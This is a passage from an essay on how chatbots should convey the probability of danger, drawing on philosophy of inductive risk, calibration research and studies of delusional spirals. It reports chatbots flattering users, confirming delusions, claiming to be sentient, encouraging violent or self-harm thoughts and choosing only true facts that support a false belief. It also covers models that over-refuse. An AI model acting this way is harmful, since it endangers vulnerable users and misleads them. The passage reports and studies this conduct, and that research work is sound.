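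An earlier discovery was easier to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is harder to check because it is only faster than earlier methods. Even when a computer has verified a proof, an expert may have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

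A friend could have given Brooks a test like the first one by encrypting a message with a standard program and asking him to read it without the key. If his mathematics was worthless, he would have failed, no matter how often ChatGPT had told him it was real.

Plausible claims can also be dangerously wrong. ChatGPT allegedly put the tenderness in Scott Winters's groin down to his old gut and pelvic trouble. The explanation fitted his history, but a scan would have been a far better test of it.

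An unlikely danger still needs more evidence to reach any given threshold, because its base rate is low. Independent checks can supply that evidence. Suppose a check comes out positive for 95% of real dangers and 5% of imagined ones, so that a positive result is 19 times as likely when the danger is real. If the initial probability of danger is one in 1,000, one positive result raises it to about 2%, which is enough for a hospital visit. A second, independent positive result raises it to about 27%, which is above the 20% threshold for using force instead of doing nothing but far below the 95% that the man with the hammer would need if he could call the police.

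The second check adds this much evidence only if it doesn't share the errors of the first. That rules out asking the same chatbot again, as Brooks did. Even a different chatbot may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, so a neighbor who looks out at the street is a better check.

Some emergencies leave no time to gather more evidence. A man with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance before he looks for a second opinion. The actions that need the most evidence are usually the hardest to undo, and for these a short delay is often worth the risk.

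### The objection that a high bar causes false reassurance

The main objection to this view is that a chatbot trained to avoid false alarms may stop mentioning real dangers. The model that stopped answering logic puzzles shows how this could happen. Refusing a puzzle does no harm, but telling someone with chest pain "I don't know" can be dangerous, and "it's probably nothing" can be worse. If a company penalizes false alarms heavily and never penalizes missed emergencies, its chatbot will reassure some users who need emergency care, and some of them will die.

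Supporters can reply that the demand for stronger evidence applies to the action, not to every mention of danger. In the hospital example, a 2% chance of a clot is above the threshold, so the chatbot should mention it and tell the user to get a scan today. It should be more than 99% sure that there is no clot before telling her that she doesn't need to see a doctor. Rudner makes the same point about the drug, and it makes false reassurance harder to justify than a false alarm.

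The same chatbot can take a man's fear of intruders seriously without encouraging him to fight. It could write, "I can't see your street, so I don't know whether anyone is there. Stay inside, lock the door, and call the police if someone tries to get in. Don't go out with a weapon." This advice is sound whether or not the intruders are real.

This reply is mostly right, but it assumes that users do only what the chatbot recommends. Some will hear "there may be someone outside" and pick up the hammer anyway. If one user in 50 does so, and each armed trip does as much harm on average as 100 lost evenings, then the expected harm from mentioning the danger is 2 evenings. Even if the mention would avert half the loss, or 500 evenings, it is justified only when the probability of danger is above 2/500, or 0.4%, which is four times a base rate of one in 1,000.

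A chatbot therefore shouldn't bring up intruders without some evidence of them, and Grok's character Ani had none when it told Hourican that killers were coming. If the user raises the fear himself, the chatbot has to respond, because ignoring it could leave him alone with the hammer. It needs to say what it can't see and suggest a safe step, even when the chance of an intruder is well below 0.4%.

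## The view that the stated probability should not depend on the stakes

On this view, a chatbot should give the same estimate of a danger whatever the user might do about it, and the stakes should affect only its advice. It would give a man reaching for a hammer and a man locking his door the same probability that somebody is outside. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the classic argument for this view in reply to Rudner's claim that scientists need stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious.

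### Jeffrey's argument

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considered a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian whether to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence that the vaccine is safe may be good enough to justify giving it to the monkey but not to the child. In that case, a scientist who declares the vaccine safe gives the physician bad guidance, and one who rejects it gives the veterinarian bad guidance. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less to lose. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the same probability that the vaccine is safe and let each decide.

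He did allow an alternative, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each case. This would be hard for a chatbot, even though it usually talks to one person at a time, because it rarely knows what that person stands to lose, and people pass its answers on to husbands and doctors whose stakes differ from theirs.

A company trains one model for millions of strangers, so its choices are more like public announcements than private advice. *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* argues that Rudner's reasoning does not apply when scientists address the public. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, warns that experts may settle doubtful cases using values their audience doesn't share. A company that trains its chatbot to overstate dangers makes that choice for all its users, and most of them will never know it was made.

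### The same 5% for two users

Suppose two women ask a chatbot about a stomach ache, and it puts each woman's chance of appendicitis at 5%. Suppose also that waiting until morning with appendicitis is as bad as losing 100 evenings, and that going to hospital tonight would avoid half of that loss. One woman lives beside a hospital, while the other lives four hours from one and would have to leave her small children alone at home. The figures are invented.

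| | Beside the hospital | Four hours away |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of going tonight, in evenings | 0.5 | 10 |
| Action threshold | 1% | 20% |
| Average gain from going if the chance is 5% | 2 | −7.5 |
| Average gain she would expect if told 30% | 14.5 | 5 |

At 5%, the first woman should go. The second should not set off yet, but she can phone a nurse and ask a neighbor to be ready to take the children if the pain gets worse.

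Suppose the chatbot tells both women 30%, to be on the safe side. The first would have gone anyway, so she gains nothing. The second leaves her children because she expects to gain 5 evenings on average, but she actually loses 7.5 on average. In general, an inflated figure changes the decision only for people whose threshold lies between the true figure and the stated one, and those people would do better to wait.

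If users set their thresholds too high because they don't realize how dangerous a burst appendix is, the chatbot could explain the danger. A defender of inflation could argue that many users make this mistake and that a false probability might offset it, but the false probability would also mislead the woman who understood the danger all along.

Inflating the probability also stops working once users learn about it. Suppose 900 people have a 5% chance of appendicitis and another 100 have a 30% chance, and the chatbot tells all 1,000 of them 30%. On average 75 of them have it, so anyone who knows about the policy will read "30%" as 7.5%. If the woman four hours away is one of the 100, she should go, but she will stay at home. The chatbot could say 60% to get her attention, but that would work only until users learned to discount it too.

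Henschen's *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* describes another way to serve people with different stakes, suggested by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. If seismologists are 95% sure that no strong earthquake is coming, they should tell residents to evacuate if being at home in an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing, rather than sound the all-clear. This is the action threshold again, since 1/20 is 5%, the chance of an earthquake. A chatbot could put it more simply: "There's about a 5% chance of appendicitis. If you can easily get to a hospital, go tonight. If going would mean leaving your children alone, phone a nurse first."

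### Whether a probability is also a judgment

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's answer in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where he argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 5%. That hypothesis can be wrong, and if the real figure is 25%, the woman four hours away will stay at home when she should leave. Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal.

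Douglas thinks his reply leads to an endless regress, in which each probability needs another to measure its reliability. Henschen answers that the regress soon ends in practice. In Douglas's dioxin example, researchers can estimate the chance that dioxins are harmless, then the chance that their statistical assumptions hold, then the chance that the pathologists classified the tumors correctly. After that they have nothing left to estimate. The example shows that the regress is short, but somebody still has to decide that the last estimate is good enough.

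*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) gives a better answer, which is that advisers can weaken a statement until it is beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence doesn't support "5%", it may support "between 2% and 15%", and if it supports neither, they can admit that they don't know. Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which tells its authors to give a probability only when they understand a process well enough, and otherwise to give a range, an order of magnitude or just the direction of a change.

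A weaker statement can be useless. "It could be appendicitis" is true and helps neither woman decide. But "between 2% and 15%" settles both decisions, because the whole range is above one woman's threshold and below the other's.

Rudner's rejoinder is therefore right on an important point, because the stakes should affect how hard the chatbot works on its estimate. If one more question could move the estimate across the user's threshold for acting, the chatbot should ask it. But the stakes don't give the chatbot a reason to say 30% when its best estimate is 5%.

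The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem for Jeffrey's view. John (2017), in *Lies, Damn'd lies and statistics*, points out that a person has no single "actual" risk, only a risk as a member of some group. A man with chest pain has one risk of a heart attack as a 45-year-old and another as a smoker. A company that wanted to frighten him could pick the group with the highest figure without saying anything false. If the chatbot names the group ("among smokers your age with this kind of pain, about 5 in 100"), he can see what the number is based on. The chatbot should also use everything it knows about him that affects the risk, whether it raises or lowers the figure.

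### How forecasters and intelligence analysts state likelihood

Weather forecasters work roughly as Jeffrey recommended. They give a farmer and a couple planning a wedding the same 70% chance of rain. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that rain forecasts are well calibrated, whereas foreign policy experts have generally been overconfident. Forecasters have the advantage of finding out the next day whether it rained, while a chatbot seldom gets feedback on whether the user had appendicitis.

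British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale of words, the Probability Yardstick, so that readers understand a term as the analyst meant it. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these ranges:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
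| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The terms describe only likelihood, so "unlikely" means the same for a bombing as for a cancelled meeting. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers Britain's register of national risks, also gives likelihood its own score, from 1 to 5. Analysts separately rate their confidence in an assessment as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their information is, how carefully they have analyzed it and how fast the situation is changing. A chatbot could do the same by writing "about 5%, but I'm unsure because nobody has examined you". This is a practical answer to Rudner because the reader learns how far to trust the number.

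Fixed scales leave some room for judgment. The Yardstick has gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 7% has to choose between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely", and the stakes could easily influence which way she rounds. Steele bases part of her defense of Rudner on the form in which advisers have to communicate. The words also vary between countries. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *The threat from large language model text generators* (2023) uses "roughly even chance" for 40% to 59%, while 45% is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale.

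In emergencies, the main problem is with words for low probabilities. "Remote chance" covers both 0.01% and 5%, but the chance that justifies going to hospital may be 1% or lower. Someone who reads that there is a "remote chance" of a heart attack can't tell whether to call an ambulance. A chatbot should use numbers for small chances of serious danger, or at least distinguish "about 1 in 20" from "about 1 in 10,000".

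### Training a model so that its readers form accurate probabilities

A probability stated in words or numbers is useful only if the reader ends up with the right probability. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) made this the goal of training. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text make calibrated predictions. Each reader can then combine the probability with what they stand to lose and choose what to do, which is Jeffrey's division of labor.

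They first had Llama 2 7B, a small model even then, write many paragraphs in response to the same request. A stronger model merged these into one summary that stated each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer to a music question and 5% named another, the summary reported both with roughly those levels of confidence. They then trained Llama 2 7B to write such summaries itself.

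In the second step, the model wrote a paragraph, and another program, standing in for a human reader, used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that this reader gave to the correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, if the true chance is p and the reader comes away believing q, the average reward is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

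which is highest when q = p. With a true chance of 5%, a reader who believes 5% earns the model about −0.20 on average. A reader who believes 30% earns it −0.40, and one who believes 1% earns it −0.24. The model therefore loses by exaggerating and also by playing the danger down. The formula contains nothing about how bad appendicitis is or how far away the hospital is.

Readers of the trained model's answers were much better calibrated than readers of answers from a similar model trained only to be accurate, and the two models were about equally accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. But the readers had instructions to ignore what they already knew. A woman with a stomach ache can't ignore her pain or a cousin's burst appendix, so she may not believe the probability is 5% even if she reads that figure in the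 text.

Later researchers have tried other ways of matching a model's words to its uncertainty. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes MetaFaith (2025), which changes the model's instructions, and RLMF (2026), which uses reinforcement learning. Both try to make a model sound sure only when it gives consistent answers to the same question. This prevents some overconfident answers, but a model can still sound sure when it is consistently wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that starts from a corrected estimate of the model's confidence, looks up hedges that match it and rewrites the answer with them.

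*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) objects that many methods adjust only a "reporting interface". A model's stated confidence can still vary when it gives the same answer in different words. The paper proposes training the answers themselves, by rewarding a model when its correct answers agree with one another and its incorrect ones don't.

Engineers can also separate the probability from the decision with steps outside the model. The method in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) first corrects the model's stated confidence to match how often it is right. The organization using the model then sets the highest error rate it will tolerate, and the system passes cases with confidence below the resulting threshold to a human. A hospital and a quiz website could use the same probabilities with different thresholds.

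Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, show why this separation may be needed. Like Mohamadi and colleagues, they found that models kept answering almost every question no matter how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence also barely changed, as Jeffrey would want.

The researchers then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On a test of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, went from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten would still have done better by never answering, because how much a separate threshold helps depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are.

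### Choosing which dangers to mention

A chatbot can be accurate about every probability it reports and still frighten users or leave them in danger, because it has to choose which ones to report. Suppose a user's headache has twelve possible dangerous causes, including carbon monoxide, each with a 0.1% chance. Listing all twelve may terrify her, although the total chance is at most 1.2%. But if the chatbot lists none and the cause is carbon monoxide, she may stay in the house and keep breathing it. Even a single estimate can sound more or less alarming depending on whether the chatbot says "a 5% chance of appendicitis" or "a 95% chance that it's something else", though both are equally true.

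At the AAP Conference (2026), a philosophy meeting in Australia, speakers made a similar objection to Jeffrey. They argued that scientific advisers do far more than assign probabilities to policymakers' hypotheses. They also help decide which actions and outcomes are worth considering. A chatbot does this too. The woman four hours away may have been thinking only of driving to hospital or going to bed, and the chatbot helped her most by suggesting a nurse and a neighbor.

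This objection shows that a chatbot can't leave every value judgment to the user. The chatbot has to judge which dangers are worth her attention, and the stakes are a good guide. It should mention carbon monoxide even if the probability is only 0.1%, because the gas can kill her tonight and she can check the detector in seconds. It can usually wait to mention an equally probable slow-growing tumor until her headaches have persisted.

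The stakes can determine what the chatbot mentions without changing the probability it states. If it brings up carbon monoxide first and the user asks how likely that is, it should still say "about 1 in 1,000". Giving the figure straight away is better, because people may reasonably assume that a chatbot wouldn't mention a danger unless it was likely.

### Users who cannot weigh a number

Jeffrey wanted scientists to supply probabilities to "the rational agents in the society". But a man who is certain his backpack holds a bomb, or who can hardly breathe, may be unable to compare a percentage with a threshold. Telling the first man that the chance of a bomb is one in a million might only make him wonder whether his is the one case in which there is a bomb.

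For such people, a plain instruction, like the one the Japanese man with the blocked artery received, is often better than a number. Supporters of Jeffrey's view can accept this, because leaving out a probability is different from misstating it. But they have to give up part of his division of labor, since the chatbot is now deciding for the user. This hardly matters with crushing chest pain or a strong smell of gas, because almost everyone would want the same decision. It matters more for the woman four hours away, because however frightened she is, the chatbot needs information about her children before it tells her to get in the car.

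A chatbot may also be too quick to assume that a worried person can't handle a probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that language models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Those users have the most to lose from a bad decision, and many can still reason well. The chatbot can give the instruction before the probability. A frightened user who asks how likely the danger is should get the same answer as a calm one.

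## The view that hedging cannot correct a belief built over a long conversation

People who hold this view think that no single overconfident sentence did the harm in the gravest cases, so adding "possibly" to any one sentence would have changed little. Allan Brooks, for example, asked ChatGPT more than fifty times whether his discovery was real, and it kept encouraging him for weeks. A probability or a careful hedge can help someone who asks a single question about a stomach ache. For a belief built over a long conversation, people who hold this view want the chatbot to stop validating the belief, break off the story and bring in other people.

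*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should count as a distinct condition, describes a gradual drift from everyday use as typical, but notes that nobody has yet established a causal link. By the time a threat appears in such a conversation, a hedge qualifies only the newest claim. If Ani had told Adam Hourican that the van might not come tonight, he would still have believed that the chatbot was conscious, that a company wanted to shut it down and that the company had sent assassins.

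### How agreement can turn a suspicion into near-certainty

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to find out whether agreement alone could do this to someone who reasons well. Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out giving each a 50% chance. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. She then talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

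1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so in this round.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
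4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, because 60% is 1.5 times 40%. To go from 50% to more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which the researchers call a catastrophic spiral, she needs 12 more replies on the false side than on the true side. This happens by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of conversations with a chatbot that is sycophantic in every round. The sycophantic chatbot does this without trying to persuade her. It agrees with whatever she says, which shifts her belief a little and makes her more likely to say the same thing again.

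Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were significantly more common with a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds than with an impartial one. They cite an estimated sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025.

Preventing the chatbot from making things up helps, but it can still choose which true fact to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the chatbot's two facts supports her, and a sycophantic chatbot will report that one. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. The user can't see the fact that it left out. While she is unsure, she says that they aren't dangerous often enough for the evidence to correct her. But once she is more than about 71% sure that they are, a chatbot that is sycophantic in every round will on average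 make her more certain, using only true facts. With these settings, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

Warning the user also helps. In another version, she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. Spirals become much rarer at every level of sycophancy, but when the chatbot is sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, they are still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50% they decline, because constant flattery is easy to spot. A warned user is at more risk from a sycophantic chatbot that states only true facts than from one that invents facts, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

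The simulated user is unrealistic in several ways. She has only two claims to choose between, no friends to ask and no evidence except what the chatbot gives her. She also doesn't fall in love with the chatbot or lose sleep. Chandra and colleagues argue that real people will be at least as vulnerable as an ideal reasoner, but real people can also ask friends or family.

The 50% starting point matters even more, because hardly anyone starts out thinking there is an even chance that assassins are coming. If the user gave a danger a 1% chance and raised it in only 1% of rounds, the chatbot would agree that she was safe in nearly all its replies, and she would almost never spiral. But frightened people don't talk about a fear in proportion to how likely they think it is. If she raised it in every message and the chatbot supported it every time, she would go from 1% to 99% in 23 rounds.

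In the same example, if hedges weakened the chatbot's replies so that each multiplied the odds by only 1.1 instead of 1.5, the user would take 97 rounds to reach 99% confidence. Brooks's conversations ran to more than a million words in about a month, so that delay would hardly have saved him.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) built the model in *The Dynamics of Delusion* from the chat logs of real users who showed delusional thinking. The model allows influence to accumulate and decay over time.

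### What the chat logs of 19 users contain

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, the support group that Brooks helped found. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and used Google's Gemini 3 to label the logs. They checked 560 labels themselves, and Gemini's label matched that of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

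The researchers found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as more than 70%, perhaps because that is an average across participants. Both figures sound worse than they are, because the markers include restating what the user said, which chatbots also do in harmless conversations. The researchers had no such conversations for comparison. More worryingly, the chatbots attributed some grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%.

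Some participants came close to the kinds of emergency described earlier. Three felt someone was watching them, and two felt they had to share their discoveries with authorities such as the media or security institutions.

Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. According to the paper's introduction and chart, the chatbots encouraged these thoughts in about a third of cases and discouraged them in about a sixth. One passage gives the encouragement rate as 17%, but this may be a mix-up, since 17% is also the rounded discouragement rate. The chatbots responded better to the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, discouraging it or suggesting outside help in 56.4% of cases, but they encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

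One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. This reply might have delayed an attack, but the chatbot still accepted that she had been murdered, and softer wording would not have fixed that.

In the logs, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average after a message from either side expressing romantic interest. The affection may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed may have been more likely both to write such messages and to stay.

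All the participants or their families had come forward because of the harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The percentages therefore describe only conversations that went badly, most of them with GPT-4o, and can't show how common such conversations are.

### How often chatbots distort users' beliefs in ordinary use

That requires a sample that doesn't depend on who comes forward. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger Claude model rated the rest. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the messages.

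One of the researchers' ratings measured reality distortion potential, meaning a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs. It was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A conversation could count as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or gave fabricated information, so this is not a count of delusional spirals. The researchers found signs that users had actually formed false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, which would be about 720 conversations in the sample.

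Some of these users acted in the real world on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. The share who took emergency action must be smaller than 0.048%, because that figure also includes people who only came to believe something false. But the data exclude anyone who acted without telling Claude.

In one group of conversations, users suspected that family members, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Hourican's phone lockout and the drone near his house became evidence in much the same way.

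A company may want its chatbot to stop validating such beliefs, but users may prefer the validation. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trains its chatbot on these ratings may make the problem worse.

Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and Claude rated its own conversations. The authors report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases, which matter most here.

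### Five chatbots and a simulated user

Psychologist Luke Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues at City University of New York and King's College London compared five models in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026). They began with a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5 and a researcher playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man. Over the conversation, Lee becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot takes the name Anima, claims to be gaining consciousness and helps him record the evidence.

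The researchers tested each model with none of this conversation, with the first 50 turns or with all of it, presenting the chatbot's side as the model's own earlier replies. They then sent one of 16 test messages, in which Lee proposed, for example, to stop taking his medication or to cut off his family. Human raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several risky behaviors, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and several protective ones, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

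| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The conversation history had opposite effects on the two groups of models. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok already scored 1.65 on the first message. GPT-5.2 and Claude became safer with 50 turns of history, apparently because it gave them more evidence that Lee was unwell.

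Claude often did what supporters of this view recommend. It stopped the exchange, told Lee that it was not conscious and was not really Anima, and admitted that it had helped build his beliefs. Then it urged him to contact other people. Nicholls and colleagues think the admission matters because a chatbot that suddenly reverses its position can seem to betray the user. GPT-5.2 refused to write a letter telling Lee's family about the simulation, and instead offered a draft in which he admitted that he was frightened and couldn't manage alone.

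Gemini tried to prevent harm without leaving the story. When Lee described suicide as a way out of the simulation, it answered that destroying his body would take him "offline". That argument worked only as long as Lee accepted Gemini's account of how the simulation operated. Claude sometimes made the same mistake, as when it told Lee "The ledger is real" while trying to talk him out of gathering followers.

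The comparison has only one user with one main delusion, and the researchers collected a single reply to nearly every test message. Lee was also a character, so nobody knows whether a real person in his state would have listened to Claude. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes the comparison for testing only five models, using a loosely controlled script and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The last criticism seems partly unfair, since Anima's supposed consciousness is a large part of Lee's story.

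In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Nicholls said it is reasonable to hold AI companies to better safety practices now that some have shown progress is possible. He added that the companies have incentives to make chatbots more intimate and engaging, which could make users more willing to believe what the chatbots say.

### Results for newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, on 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users. Many of its researchers had also worked on the study of 19 users, and it used most of the same logs. Each model received the messages up to a certain point and wrote the next reply, which another AI model then judged.

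In the original logs, the chatbots showed delusional behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, at a rate of 86.2%. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for Grok 4.20 without its reasoning mode. The researchers had deliberately picked the worst stretches of the logs, so comparing newer models with the original conversations exaggerates the improvement. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same stretches, its rate was 50.3%, which is a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4 and still shows a large improvement. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate was 32.3%.

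Moore and colleagues also found that longer histories made GPT-5.4 more likely to show delusional behaviors and less likely to discourage violence. With 350 more messages of history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This seems to conflict with the finding that a long history made GPT-5.2 and Claude safer. The results may differ because Lee's conversation became steadily more alarming, so each part added warning signs, whereas real logs may contain long stretches of friendly talk that make those signs harder to notice. If so, a company that tests its chatbot only on well-constructed scripts will overestimate its safety.

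Both teams also accessed the models through programming interfaces meant for developers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the output of such interfaces with that of the apps people use, which researchers almost never test. An app may add hidden instructions and memories of earlier conversations, and either could change how the chatbot responds to a delusion.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

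Psychiatrists have long had to respond to delusions without arguing or agreeing. Clinical guidance advises them to acknowledge the person's distress without endorsing the belief, and to steer them toward coping and care. A chatbot could write to a man who expects assassins, "You sound terrified, and I made it worse by playing along. I have no information about anyone coming to your house. Who could you phone right now?"

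*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting models to suggest help to distressed users. The researchers simulated 4,200 conversations in which users became increasingly distressed, with or without a delusion. When asked to rate distress, the models recognized it in almost every late message, but some rarely acted on it if the user was also deluded. OLMo-3-7B, a small model, suggested help in 37.2% of its replies during the most serious phase without a delusion and in only 8.3% with one. Telling models to assess the user's distress before replying therefore didn't address their failure to act on it, and the benefits disappeared when the user had a delusion.

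A more specific check worked better than a standing instruction to be safe, which had no clear effect. The researchers had a model first judge whether the user was deluded and then write itself advice on how to respond, which significantly reduced how often it confirmed delusions. But the judgments were often wrong. Llama-3.1-8B found delusions in 62% of messages from users who were only distressed, and OLMo missed 80% of actual delusions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies without any such check, so the check would mostly help weaker models. The simulations also left out delusions of persecution, the kind that led Hourican to arm himself.

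*AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a similar method, which gives the chatbot a running score of how delusional the user's language is. In simulated conversations, replies that took the score into account substantially reduced the escalation. It is unclear whether the chatbot needs regular reminders or only one at the start. Liu, Zheng and colleagues compare the two in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, but with only nine conversations for each method, they could detect only a large difference.

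Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI has ended open-ended role-play for users under 18. One of their participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character, which suggests that adults can be at risk too. A ban would take a harmless pastime away from many people. Nicholls and his colleagues suggest having the chatbot ask whether the user is role-playing, but they don't think this would be enough, since a model can slip into a story without any sign that the user is in danger. Grok never asked Lee, although its notes to itself sometimes recorded that he seemed to be playing a game.

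Chatbots can also remind users to take breaks. California's law on companion chatbots requires these reminders at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. None of the studies above tested them, but the chat logs give some reason to doubt that they work. The 19 users were already interrupted often, since their 4,761 separate conversations had a median length of only 14 messages. One user pasted the same message into new conversations to bring back the chatbot's personality, and a chatbot with memory can continue the story without such a message. A break probably helps more if the user spends it with other people or, as Brooks did, puts the question to a chatbot that hasn't been given the story.

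OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature involves someone the user knows, but it responds to talk of self-harm, so a man waiting with a hammer for assassins might not trigger it. Nobody appears to have tested whether it can interrupt a delusional spiral. A user may also stop trusting the person he named, just as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly stopped trusting his father.

Human reviewers can catch some of the errors automated systems make. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it would send conversations to human reviewers when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. In the chat-log study, Gemini flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but the researchers confirmed only 82 of them, so 38% of the flags were false alarms. But reviewers who see only flagged messages can't help with those the system misses. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could join flagged chats, because many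 participants went through repeated crises and a phone number may not be enough for everyone.

### Whether plain uncertainty at the start could prevent a spiral

Hedging may be too weak to undo a belief that has grown for weeks, but expressing uncertainty could still stop some spirals from starting. Sharma and colleagues found that the second most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, after sycophantic validation, was false precision, a calibration failure in which it made specific claims about things it couldn't know. If Ani had told Hourican that it had no way of tracking a drone, he would have had no call sign or altitude to treat as inside information.

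The simulations also suggest that doubt works best early, while facts still tend to correct the user's belief. Aquilina and colleagues found that the longer a chatbot had gone along with a delusional premise, the less likely it was to suggest help. They call this "narrative debt" and present it as a hypothesis, because the correlation doesn't prove that the earlier agreement caused the later failure to suggest help. Still, it is a good reason to question the first false premise as soon as it appears.

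The chat logs can't show how often early doubt works, because they contain only conversations in which nothing stopped the spiral in time.

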